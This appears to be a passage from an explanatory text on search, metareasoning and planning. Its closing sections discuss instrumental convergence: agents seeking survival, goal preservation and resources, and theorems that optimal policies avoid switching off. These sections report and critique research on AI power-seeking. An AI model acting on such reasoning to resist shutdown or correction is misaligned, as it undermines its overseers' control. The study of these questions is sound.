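Like the index rule for deciding when to search, these rules assume that trying one means reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the ticket machine works only 15% of the time. Its score is then 0.075, so the ratio rule puts the office first, with 0.09. Suppose also that the office fails only when the coach is full, which happens 10% of the time, and that the machine displays a message when the coach is full. If the traveller tries the machine first, she gets a ticket 15% of the time, learns that the coach is full 10% of the time, and has to queue the other 75%. That takes 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5 minutes on average, whereas starting with the queue takes 10. Her chance of getting a ticket is the same either way, so she should try the machine first, contrary to the ratio rule.

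Weitzman thought it plausible that an agent should favour options that reveal something about the others, but he saw no simple way to build this into a rule. Later work supports his caution. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when payoffs can depend on each other in any way, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn, unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false.

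Some kinds of dependence don't affect the ranking. In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon consider an object that is in exactly one of several boxes. Not finding it in one box makes every other box more likely, so the chances are not independent. But all the remaining probabilities rise by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Someone who has lost a ticket in one of four pockets can therefore rank the pockets by *p*/*c* at the start and keep to that order.

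### When the probabilities are unknown

The traveller may have no idea how likely her colleague is to say yes. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) studies an agent that knows what each option costs to examine and what a success would be worth, but nothing about the probabilities. The agent judges a strategy by its regret, which is the difference between what the strategy earns and what the agent could have earned had it known the payoffs in advance. It picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

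With a single option, the agent should decide at random whether to look. Suppose a success is worth 30 and looking costs 10. If the agent looks with probability α, its expected regret is 10α when there is nothing to find and 20(1 − α) when there is a success. At α = 2/3 both are about 6.7, and any other α makes one of them larger.

With several options, the agent can also regret examining the wrong ones. Auster and Che prove that, for any strategy, regret is largest when at most one option is a success. Further successes could only help the agent, while a perfectly informed agent would still take the cheapest successful option. If the agent plans against the worst probability distribution with at most one success, it should still examine options in descending order of *p*/*c*, where *p* is an option's probability of success under that distribution.

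Weitzman's stopping rule no longer holds, because each failure makes the remaining options more promising. The agent may therefore examine an option that isn't worth examining on its own. It treats some groups of options as a unit, and either skips the whole group or examines its options until one succeeds or none are left.

Having more options can discourage such an agent from searching at all. If exactly one of *n* equally likely options is a success and each costs *c* to examine, finding it costs (*n* + 1)*c*/2 on average. If *c* = 2 and a success is worth 30, the average cost is 10 with nine options but 40 with 39, which is more than the success is worth. As the costs of the 39 options become more alike, the chance that the agent starts searching falls to zero. An agent with definite probabilities could ignore the extra 30 options, so having them would never make it worse off. Auster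 and Che suggest that recommendations can help by giving the agent somewhere to start.

Minimising the largest regret seems too cautious for most everyday problems. The traveller probably has some idea how often colleagues give each other lifts, and this rule would ignore it. An agent can also learn probabilities if it faces the same sort of choice repeatedly. For independent options, Beyhaghi and Cai report that the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best expected result grows roughly as *n*/ε². But someone choosing between unfamiliar options for the first time has no past results to learn from.

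### Taking an option without looking

Weitzman's agent must examine an option before taking it, but real agents can often skip this step. If the traveller knows that the coach always has seats and that she can just turn up, calling the company wastes £1. She should ring the colleague and, if there is no lift, walk to the coach station. This plan is worth −1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = £13 on average. If she has to call to book her seat, the £1 is part of the cost of taking the coach.

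Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that being able to choose an option without examining it can also change the order in which options should be examined. Suppose a student has offers from two schools and can visit either for 0.25. School A will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. Their reservation values are 4 and 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first, which yields about 2.56 on average.

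If the student can accept a place without visiting it, visiting B first is the better plan and is worth about 2.63. If B is worth nothing, the student accepts A unseen and saves the cost of visiting it. If B is worth 3, the student visits A to find out whether it is better. A student who starts with A can't save a visit in the same way, because B is too risky to accept unseen.

Adding a third school can make any fixed ranking wrong. School C is worth 10 with probability 0.05, 1.5 with probability 17/60, and otherwise nothing. The student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. The next visit should be to A if C is worth 1.5, or to B if C is worth nothing. Doval identifies special cases where Weitzman's order remains best, but no single score for each option works in general.

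Finding the best strategy is hard in general, but a simpler one can do well. Beyhaghi and Cai describe strategies that fix in advance the order in which the agent considers its options and which ones it will examine before taking. The best of these always achieves at least 80% of the highest possible expected value. For someone choosing between a few coaches and taxis, the remaining 20% may not be worth the extra thought.

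### The cost of working out a ranking

So far, we have counted what the agent spends on calls and visits, but not the time it spends calculating. Deciding what to think about is called metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the standard approach, in which each possible piece of thinking has a value of computation. This is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for the resources the thinking uses, usually time or energy. The agent should do whatever thinking has the highest value.

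Working this out can be harder than the original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm study agents with a fixed budget of time for thinking or gathering information. They prove that three kinds of decision are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method:

- **Dividing time between problems.** This is hard even if the agent knows exactly how much each extra hour on each problem would gain. It becomes easy if returns always diminish, but often they don't, because many methods need some time to set up before they produce anything.
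- **Choosing which option to evaluate next.** This is hard even if evaluating an option takes a single step with only two possible results.
- **Choosing which questions to ask about the current situation.** This is hard even if each question has only one possible answer in each situation. If several answers are possible, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

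One of their examples shows why such choices can't always be made one at a time. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Its goal is to climb down a staircase or jump a hole, but a mistake would destroy it, so it must be certain what the gap is before it does either. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can be enough by itself. With time for two, it should first drop something, then choose the second test according to what it hears.

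These results are consistent with Weitzman's easy rule, because his agent pays for each examination separately and so can calculate one number for each option and sort them. An agent with a fixed budget has to find a set of examinations that fits the budget, which is like packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. Conitzer and Sandholm use this packing problem in their proofs for the first two decisions, and leave for future research the case where thinking is unlimited but reduces the agent's payoff. The traveller faces both conditions, since every minute reduces her payoff and she has to arrive by noon.

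Hardness results also concern the worst cases among large problems. With three options, she could compare every order in her head. Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning, and approximate versions can still help. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), AI agents that explicitly decided what work was worth doing next did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. They also used more of their budget than the comparison agents, which may explain part of the improvement.

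Deciding how to decide also takes time, which creates a risk of regress. One way to avoid this is to do that work beforehand. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that evolution or an individual's development could have already shaped a person's ways of thinking, so the person doesn't have to work them out for each decision.

### Accepting something good enough

Herbert Simon proposed a simpler approach in 1955. An agent that satisfices decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. Dean's (2017) lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* give the example of a buyer who wants an automatic car with a five-star safety rating for less than $10,000. The buyer walks around the lot and buys the first car that meets these conditions, without estimating any probabilities or comparing it with the cars further along. Bettis and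 Hu (2018) argue in *Bounded Rationality, Heuristics, Computational Complexity, and Artificial Intelligence* that computational complexity theory can give this approach a sounder basis.

Complexity explains why an agent might not look for the best strategy, but it doesn't show that satisficing works well. How well it works depends partly on the threshold. When all the options look alike in advance, Weitzman's rule is a form of satisficing, with the options' common reservation value as the threshold. For example, if examining a taxi offer costs £1 and its value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £20, the reservation value *z* satisfies (20 − *z*)²/40 = 1, so the traveller should accept the first offer worth more than about £13.70. When the options differ, the threshold under Weitzman's rule falls during the search, because the agent examines options with the highest reservation values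 first.

An agent doesn't always need the same difficult calculations to set a good threshold, because the end sometimes supplies one. If the traveller only cares about being at the meeting by noon, any journey that gets her there by then is good enough, as in the earlier case where any success will do. In other cases she can rely on experience of similar choices, or lower her standards if she finds no option that meets them.

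A satisficer still needs a sensible order. Suppose the traveller will accept anything worth at least £10. If she rings the coach company first, she takes the seat and ends up with £9 after paying for the call. If she rings her colleague first, she ends up with £12.20 on average, as much as she would by following Weitzman's rule. She can see that this order is better without calculating reservation values, because the lift would be good enough to make the other call unnecessary.

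## Putting means in the right order

The ratio rule and Weitzman's rule both assume the agent can try its options in any order, but often it can't. If the traveller has no number for the colleague with the car, she has to ring the office before she can ask for a lift. *Nested search* (2026) gives the examples of students who must pass introductory courses before they take advanced ones and websites that make users follow a fixed sequence of steps.

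Ordering the steps of a single plan is a different problem from ordering alternatives. An agent trying alternatives can stop at the first success, but a plan works only if all its steps do, and one step can undo the effect of another.

### Digging through a poor slice to reach a rich one

In Simon and Kadane's treasure hunt, the digger must remove earth in slices from the top down. Suppose there is at most one treasure and each slice takes one unit of effort to dig. The north site has two slices, with a 0.05 chance of the top one containing the treasure and a 0.6 chance of the one below containing it. The south site has a single slice with a chance of 0.25.

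A greedy digger always takes the most promising slice within reach, so he starts in the south. That turns out to be a mistake:

- South first, then both north slices: 1 + 0.75 + 0.70 = 2.45 units on average.
- Both north slices first, then south: 1 + 0.95 + 0.35 = 2.30 units.

The top slice's own ratio of 0.05 ignores the fact that digging it gives access to the rich slice. Kadane and Simon therefore score whole blocks of steps. The treasure can be in only one place, so the chances add up, and the north block scores (0.05 + 0.6)/2 = 0.325 per unit, which beats 0.25. (If each slice could hold a treasure independently of the others, the block would have a chance of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62 and an expected cost of 1.95, and would score about 0.318.)

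To find the blocks, they use a reduction that Michael Garey published in 1973. For slices that branch downward like a tree, it works as follows:

1. Find a slice that has others directly below it, with nothing further below those.
2. Compare it with the best of the slices directly below. If the lower one has at least as high a ratio, merge the two into a block, work out the block's ratio, and compare again with whatever remains below.
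3. If everything directly below has a lower ratio, detach those slices, so that they depend only on whatever lies above the upper slice. They would come after the upper slice anyway.
4. When no dependencies are left, sort the blocks by ratio.

In the example, the rich lower slice has a higher ratio than the top slice, so the two merge immediately. If the lower slice had a chance of only 0.02, the digger would detach it, and the order would be south, top slice, lower slice.

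Merging is safe for the same reason that the ratio rule works. If the digger dug the top slice, then did something with a lower ratio than the rich slice, and only then dug the rich slice, he could save effort by swapping the last two steps. Geiger and Barnett use this argument to show that the slice with the highest ratio should come immediately after the one above it. Their version of the method takes time that grows with the square of the number of slices.

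The chances are usually guesses, and a small change in them can completely change the order. But Orponen and Greiner (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies*, prove that the cost of the best order is much less sensitive to such changes than the order itself. In the example, the digger should start in the north if the rich slice's chance is above 0.45. If he believes it is 0.6 when it is really 0.4, he starts at the wrong site, but this raises his average cost by only 0.05 units.

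### Dependencies that don't form a tree

Kadane and Simon's central theorem covers any pattern of dependencies between steps. The agent compares every set of steps that includes all the steps its members depend on. At least one optimal order starts with the set that has the highest ratio, and the agent then applies the same rule to the remaining steps. Kadane and Simon showed in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (1977) that an order is optimal if and only if their algorithm can find it.

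Even with the theorem, finding the best order is NP-hard when a step can depend on several others, as Orponen and Greiner note. The same problem arises in scheduling jobs on a machine, and Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh (2016) report in *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* that any order that respects the blocks is still within a factor of two of the best one. Arranging the steps inside a block remains hard.

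If some successes are worth more than others, the agent needs a version of Weitzman's reservation value that takes account of what each option leads to. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the payoff in hand at which the agent is indifferent between stopping and continuing in the best way from there. Ringing the colleague cost £1 and had a 0.2 chance of securing a lift worth £30, so its reservation value was £25. If the traveller must first spend £1 on a call to the office, the two calls form a block whose value *z*, in pounds, solves 0.2 × (30 − *z*) = 2, so *z* = 20. The coach's value is still £9, so she should make both calls before she rings the coach company.

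Boodaghians and colleagues show how to compute these values quickly when the dependencies form a tree. The agent then opens whichever available option has the highest value. For more general dependencies, even getting close to the best result is NP-hard, and the best strategy may have no fixed order.

Geiger and Barnett show how this can happen even when every success is equally good. In their example, digging a slice may reveal that nothing lies below it. Slices X, Y and Z are at the surface. V lies under both X and Y, and W lies under both X and Z. If X is empty, the digger's next choice depends on whether he also learned that nothing lies below it. If he did, V and W are worthless, so he compares Y with Z. If he didn't, he compares the block of Y and V with the block of Z and W. No list he writes before he starts can be right in both cases.

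### The Sussman anomaly

In a plan where every step has to work, steps that interfere with each other cause the trouble. The standard example is a puzzle named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Three blocks are on a table, and a robot can move one block at a time, but only if nothing is on top of that block.

```
Start        Goal

               A
C              B
A   B          C
```

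The goal has two parts: A on B, and B on C. A simple planner deals with one part and then the other. Suppose it starts with A on B:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move A onto B. This part of the goal is done.
3. To get B onto C, the robot has to free B, so it moves A back to the table and undoes its work.
4. Move B onto C.
5. Move A onto B again.

Starting with B on C is worse:

1. Move B onto C. The blocks now form a tower with A at the bottom.
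2. To free A, move B back to the table, which undoes the first move.
3. Move C to the table.
4. Move A onto B.

Now A is on B but B is on the table, so the robot has to take A off, put B on C and put A back on B, bringing the total to seven moves. The shortest plan takes three moves: put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. The first and last moves help get A onto B, and the middle one gets B onto C. A planner that finishes all its work on one part of the goal before starting the other can't find this plan.

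Building from the bottom up is not enough, because the planner that put B on C first was already doing that. It overlooked that C had to be on the table. If the goal had listed this as a separate part, the planner could have achieved the three parts from the bottom up without undoing anything. So the difficulty comes partly from how the goal is described.

Treating the parts of a goal separately is still a reasonable way to start. Tate (1975) observed that it can drastically reduce the search in many problems, although it restricts which problems a planner can solve. His program INTERPLAN treated subgoals as independent until it detected an interaction, then analysed the goal's structure to redirect the search. Sussman's program, HACKER, made simplifying assumptions that led to a few predictable kinds of mistake, which it then repaired.

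### Deciding the order only where steps conflict

The simple planner fixed the order of its work before it had any reason to prefer one order. Partial-order planning avoids this. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) represented a plan as a partly ordered set of actions. He pointed out that plans need not be linear, even though agents usually carry them out one step at a time.

Later planners of this kind also record why each step is in the plan. A causal link states that one step produces a condition that another step needs. If a third step could destroy the condition in between, the planner moves that step before the producer or after the consumer. Applied to Sussman's blocks, the method goes like this:

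1. The planner adds "move B onto C" and "move A onto B", and leaves their order open.
2. Moving B requires nothing to be on B, which is true at the start. Moving A onto B would make it false, so A has to move after B.
3. Moving A requires nothing to be on A, so the planner adds "move C to the table" and places it before A's move.
4. Moving C requires nothing to be on C. Moving B onto C would make that false, so C has to move before B.

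The three constraints allow only one order, C, B, A, which is the shortest plan. In most plans, the constraints allow many orders. For example, five errands that don't affect each other can be done in 5! = 120 orders, and a partial-order planner represents all of them as one plan.

Leaving the order of actions open can save a great deal of search. Suppose six conditions still need attention, and each has three actions that would achieve it. A planner that works backward and immediately fixes each action's place has 6 × 3 = 18 options at every choice, or 18⁴ = 104,976 sequences of four choices. A partial-order planner can pick any one condition and consider only the three actions for it, because it will have to deal with the others eventually. Even if it needs eight choices instead of four, it has only 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations to consider. However, it is harder to tell what will be true at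 a given point in a plan whose order is still open.

The traveller can also leave much of the order of her steps undecided. She has to charge her phone before she buys the ticket, but she can buy the ticket before, during or after her walk to the coach station.

### Settling the coarse steps first

Partial-order planning postpones decisions about order. An agent can also postpone decisions about detail, which is called hierarchical planning. It first makes a short plan from coarse steps, such as getting to the right town and then getting to the client's office, and works out each step later. A plan with twelve detailed steps and ten options for each has 10¹² possible combinations. If the agent first chooses four coarse steps, also with ten options each, and then expands each into three detailed ones, it considers at most 10⁴ + 4 × 10³ = 14,000.

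That figure assumes that the agent never has to revise the coarse plan. In a later survey of planning methods, Sacerdoti warns that a plan can look workable at the coarse level and still fail when the agent fills in the details. For example, if the traveller's coarse plan leaves out money, she might spend her last ten pounds in cash on the coach, then discover that the local bus to the client's office accepts only cash.

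An agent can safely refine a coarse plan if it can expand every coarse step into detailed steps that

- can start from the situation in which the earlier steps leave the world,
- produce every effect that the rest of the plan relies on, and
- don't destroy anything that the other coarse steps still need.

Each part of the plan then leaves the next one what it needs, so the whole plan works. The traveller's payment broke the last condition, and paying by phone would have met it. Some ways of dividing a problem guarantee that the agent can refine any coarse plan that works at its own level, provided the problem has a solution. Planning researchers call this the downward refinement property. Where it holds, the agent never has to return to the coarse level.

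It often doesn't hold, or the agent can't tell whether it does. Sacerdoti's practical solution is to check during each expansion that the detailed steps achieve the intended effects of the coarse ones, and to patch the plan if they don't. This takes little computation because the hierarchy leaves only a few effects to check.

Sacerdoti also argues that an agent in an unpredictable world shouldn't complete every detail before it acts. It should rough out the whole plan and then work out the critical parts, which include whatever it has to do first. They also include what he calls "choke points", where the details of one part affect the broad shape of another. The traveller needs to settle the ticket and the walk now, but can choose a sandwich later. She won't need the route from the coach stop to the client's office for two hours, but she should check now how long it takes. If it takes forty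 minutes, the ten o'clock coach may be too late. (Whether to rethink the rest of a plan while carrying it out is a separate question.)

### When to look before acting

The traveller can ring the coach company to find out whether there is a seat, or walk to the coach station and see. Let *q* be the chance that the coach is full, *L* the time she wastes if she walks there for nothing, and *c* the time a call takes. Ringing first saves her

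*qL* − *c*

minutes on average. If a wasted trip costs 30 minutes and a call takes three, she should ring if the chance that the coach is full is above 10%. But the answer is useful only if it could change what she does next. If the taxi rank is beside the coach station, she will walk there anyway, and she can find out about the seat when she arrives.

When a plan has several doubtful requirements, the agent looks for a failure, because a single failure rules out the plan. The ratio rule therefore applies with the chance of failure in place of the chance of success. According to *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), if the requirements are independent, the agent should start with the one most likely to fail per unit of time or money spent checking it. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the coach is full, which takes two minutes to check, and a 0.1 probability that the driver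 will refuse the traveller's case, which takes four. Asking about the seat first takes 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.8 minutes on average, and asking about the case first takes 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8.

An agent that will learn something on the way can make a contingent plan, which branches on what it finds. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 1996) describes a robot that wants to enter a laboratory but doesn't know whether the door is locked or where the key is. Its key sensor is sometimes wrong. The robot can act only on what it senses and remembers, so the instruction in its plan has to be "if the sensor reports the key, try to pick it up" rather than "if the key is here, pick it up". Poole regards looking for something as an ordinary action, like opening one's eyes, that changes the world so that the sensors reveal more.

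He ranks plans by expected utility, which also shows how much caution is worthwhile. Suppose a robot gains 1,000 units of utility by getting into the laboratory and loses 1,000 by falling down the stairs. The direct route to the door passes the stairs and uses 50 units of resources, while the safe route uses 70. If the robot is sure to get in unless it falls, it should take the safe route when the chance of falling is above 20/2,000, or 1%.

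A contingent plan that makes twenty yes-or-no observations may have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 branches. Ünlüyurt points out that the agent doesn't need to write them all down if it has a quick procedure that uses the results so far to pick the next observation. It will run that procedure at most twenty times. The agent can also make its observations in a fixed order, whatever they reveal, which is simpler but can be less efficient. In *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, McDermott gives agents that must react fast a default plan that already includes steps for sensing the world. A planner then tries to improve that plan and swaps in any better version it finds.

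### How hard planning is

Planning is hard even for an agent that knows everything relevant and whose actions always work. If *n* yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2*ⁿ* possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. With 30 facts, it could take hundreds of millions of steps. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. If the agent accepts only reasonably short plans, the problem is probably easier, but it is still NP-hard.

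Uncertainty makes planning harder. When actions can have several outcomes but the agent always sees the resulting state, deciding whether there is a plan that is sure to succeed takes exponential time in the worst case. When the agent sees only part of the state, the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

The usual reply is that real problems have structure that a planner can exploit, as Sussman's blocks do. Finding the shortest plan for a large set of blocks is NP-hard, but finding a decent plan is easy. The robot first moves to the table every block that is in the wrong place or above one that is, then builds the towers from the bottom up. It moves each of these blocks at most twice, and any plan has to move each at least once, so this plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest. The method works because the table always has room and the robot can always take a tower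 apart.

Sacerdoti reports that in early planning programs, general methods such as means-ends analysis were not enough to solve problems of any real complexity. The improvements he describes mostly rely on extra knowledge, such as which subgoals matter most, or that a route-finding algorithm can be used to get a robot into a room.

This reply is convincing for agents that already know the structure of their problem. The traveller knows that buying a ticket rarely interferes with walking, and that coaches and taxis are alternatives she can consider separately. An agent in an unfamiliar setting may not know which of its steps interfere with each other or which it can undo. It may have to learn this by trying them, which is risky when it can't undo a step.

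## Means that serve almost any end

An agent in an unfamiliar setting can still collect things that are likely to be useful whatever happens. The traveller charged her phone to buy a coach ticket, but if the coach had been full, she could have used the phone to call a taxi, look up the slow train or warn the client that she'd be late. The phone is a general means, useful for many ends or along many paths, whereas a ticket for the ten o'clock coach is a specific means, useful for only one end or along one path to it.

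Some subgoals, called convergent instrumental goals, may be so general that agents with very different terminal goals would all have reason to pursue them. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expect an intelligent agent to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. Bostrom adds better technology, and later writers add power.

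Survival serves almost any end, because an agent that no longer exists can do nothing more for it. Keeping the same desires also helps, because an agent whose desires have changed will probably stop working towards the old ones. Clearer thinking helps an agent find better plans, and resources and technology let it carry out plans that it otherwise couldn't.

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

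1. Certain means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its end, for a wide range of ends and in a wide range of situations.
2. Rational agents tend to pursue whatever would raise their chance of achieving their ends.
3. So agents with a wide range of ends will tend to pursue those means.

Bostrom applies this to AI using the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, someone who knows only that a system is intelligent can't infer its final goal but may still be able to predict what it will collect. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the argument for catastrophic risk also assumes it is hard to make sure, before releasing a system, that training has removed its tendency to seek power. It further assumes that a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities would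 be a serious danger to people.

The first premise allows exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its mind would delay the delivery. The premise is also less clear than it looks, because such arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

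### Handing the problem to a later self

One proposal, P2B, reduces the whole list to the single maxim of bringing about more or better planning towards one's goal. P2B stands for "Plan to P2B Better". The name contains itself because a good plan usually includes steps that improve later plans.

On this view, an agent that survives can continue planning for its goal, and protecting its desires from change keeps it planning for that same goal. Self-improvement makes it better at planning. Resources give it more options and more computing power to compare them.

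The proposal also explains how an instrumental goal helps an agent that can't reach its end by any obvious action. The agent passes the problem to someone better placed, usually its own later self. Plugging in the phone doesn't get the traveller any closer to the meeting, but in five minutes the traveller will still want to get there and will have a working phone. People do this on a small scale all the time, as when someone reading a phone while walking through a building glances up so that a second later they will know where the door handle is.

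An agent's later self can be better placed to reach an end because it is closer to that end or because it can get closer faster. Leaving the work to the later self helps only if that self still has the same end, which is why goal preservation is among the means that serve almost any end. An agent that can reach its end in one obvious step has no reason to leave anything to a later self.

One objection is that P2B is true by definition. "Planning" here includes carrying out plans and following rules of thumb that give similar results, and "better" includes being closer to the goal, so almost anything useful counts as better planning. Defenders of P2B accept this, and say it is valuable because it gives a single framework for thinking about agency.

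Another objection is that resources could equally be the fundamental item. Better planning lets an agent use resources that it couldn't use before, so one could say that planning serves resource acquisition. A defender might reply that agents reach their ends by carrying out plans, but they also reach them by using resources. Neither seems more basic, since a traveller needs both a plan for the journey and the money for the fare.

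Another problem is that an agent could in principle act from a table that lists the best action for every situation. Nothing could improve its planning, yet the listed actions might still include staying alive and keeping its options open. Defenders can answer that anything that acts like a planner is one, but that answer again relies on the broad definition. The idea of a better-placed later self withstands all three objections because it doesn't depend on how one defines planning.

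### What makes a means general

Money is a more general means than a coach ticket, and its usefulness for many things is only part of the reason. It helps to distinguish a type of means, such as gold, from its instances, such as a particular gold ring.

- Instances are *interchangeable in use* if almost any plan that uses one would work about as well with another. Two equal pieces of gold are like this.
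- Instances are *convertible* if an agent can easily turn one into another. A British ticket machine won't take euros, but their owner can change them into pounds.
- The *set of possible motives* for a means contains all the ends for which an agent might plausibly be pursuing it. This set is very large for money and small for a coach ticket.

Either of the first two properties can be present without the other. A gold nugget in a remote river would be as useful as the one in someone's hand, but having one doesn't make it easier to get the other. Having euros does make it easier to get pounds, but the two aren't equally useful.

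An agent usually needs only one of these two properties. If it loses one instance and still has another, it can use the second directly or convert it. Skill can sometimes serve in place of both, so how general a means is depends partly on who is using it. A master carpenter who wanted maple and has only cherry can't turn cherry into maple, and the original design may not suit cherry, but she can adapt the design and get a similar result for similar effort. A beginner might have to go back to the timber yard.

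A means is general when many ends call for it and its instances can replace one another, directly or with little effort. The second condition rules out a means like "do something involving matter", which would serve nearly every end only because it covers so many unrelated things.

### Why agents make resources more interchangeable

Energy was once a much less general-purpose resource than it is now. A medieval farmer needed food for himself, fodder for the ox, firewood for the stove and a river for the mill. He couldn't heat his house with the river or grind wheat with the firewood, so he had little use for the idea of energy as a single resource.

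Someone with a hand-cranked generator could eat butter for the energy to turn the crank and charge a phone. Butter can't charge a phone directly, so the generator makes it useful for an end that it couldn't serve before.

Agents have a reason to build such converters whenever the form of a resource that suits their end is not the easiest to get. One converter can also give more agents a reason to build the next. Suppose that one person needs electricity, which is the hardest to get, another needs a turning shaft, and a third needs heat, which is the easiest.

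1. At first, only the person who needs electricity gains from a generator, which turns motion into electricity.
2. Once there is a generator, two people gain from a steam engine, which turns heat into motion.
3. Once there is a steam engine, all three gain from a cheaper source of heat.

The order is simplified, since people built steam engines long before electric generators. But it shows how a resource can become steadily more interchangeable without anyone intending it.

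Using a common form also saves work. With six forms of energy, including electricity, converting each directly to every other would take 6 × 5 = 30 kinds of converter. Converting through electricity takes only ten, two for each of the other five forms. Money similarly saves traders from having to exchange each kind of good directly for every other.

Holding means that serve almost any end also has drawbacks. The agent loses something each time it converts them into something else, and they are worth stealing because anyone can use them for anything. A thief can use a traveller's cash much more easily than a ticket in her name.

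### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a precise version of the claim that agents with different goals will favour the same means. It uses Markov decision processes, the model of states, actions and rewards that Halpern and colleagues extended to undiscovered actions. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible.

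Take a robot that can either switch itself off or go into a hall, which leads to a kitchen and a garden.

```
start --> off
start --> hall --> kitchen
          hall --> garden
```

Once it is off, in the kitchen or in the garden, it stays there for good. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so the moment it spends in the hall makes no difference. Suppose the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1, in some order. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign these rewards:

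| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Hall |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Hall |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Hall |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Hall |

The hall is the better choice in four cases out of six. With *n* final states beyond the hall, all with different rewards, the hall is better in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, which is 91% when *n* is ten.

The theorems define "most" in the same spirit. Start with any assignment of rewards to states, and list all the ways of reshuffling those rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, whatever assignment one starts with, at least as many reshufflings favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues proved two main results of this kind:

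- For agents that maximise average reward, compare the long-run patterns of states that the agent can settle into after each action. If one action's set contains a relabelled copy of the other's, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that could be best, the action with the larger set tends to be optimal.
- For agents that discount future rewards, a similar result holds at every discount rate. But the copy has to match the whole future step by step, and the agent must have no other way of reaching the states that either action leads to.

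The first result applies to the robot, because "stay in the kitchen" is a relabelled copy of "stay off" and the garden is an additional option. The second result doesn't apply, because the robot reaches "off" in one step and the kitchen in two. The second would apply if the robot could also stay in the hall, since "stay in the hall" would then match "stay off" exactly.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and not counting the reward for that state itself. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two independent rewards.

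The claim that optimal policies seek power in this sense is not a tautology, because power measures how much an agent could get on average, not how often an action is best. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and an alternative leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

The proofs cover finite environments in which the agent sees the full state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. A chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

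### Options that the agent can't find

An agent that knows only part of its world may gain nothing from an option. Some sequence of actions would get the traveller a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win the lottery, since she doesn't know which ticket to buy.

Turner and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by replacing the optimal policy in their definition with the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, the left-hand route leads to two final states, both easy to find. The right-hand route leads to three, but only one is easy to find, because the other two each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰.

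If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right-hand route has a power of 3/4 on the original definition, and the left-hand route 2/3. For an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions, the right-hand route is worth only 1/2, while the left is still worth 2/3. So an agent that wants to keep its options open should count only the options it is likely to discover and be able to use. It can also gain power by learning about the options it already has.

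### Whether the count says anything about real agents

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this counting is a poor guide to behaviour because it gives every reshuffling of the rewards the same weight. Suppose the robot's designers replace "off" with a sealed dormitory of 18 rooms, where it can move about freely but never leave. The robot could now settle in 20 places, 18 of them in the dormitory. By the same count, it should go into the dormitory 90% of the time.

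Thorstad thinks either answer is awkward. If the prediction is right, designers can make such agents harmless by offering them a big enough dormitory. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the rooms are much alike, then the number of states doesn't show much about shutdown either.

Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the reshuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he came close to having. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

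This criticism seems right about prediction, because predicting what a particular agent will do requires knowing how it came to have its goals. But the theorem still shows that someone who has to prepare for an end they don't yet know, and has no reason to expect one outcome over another, does well to choose the hall.

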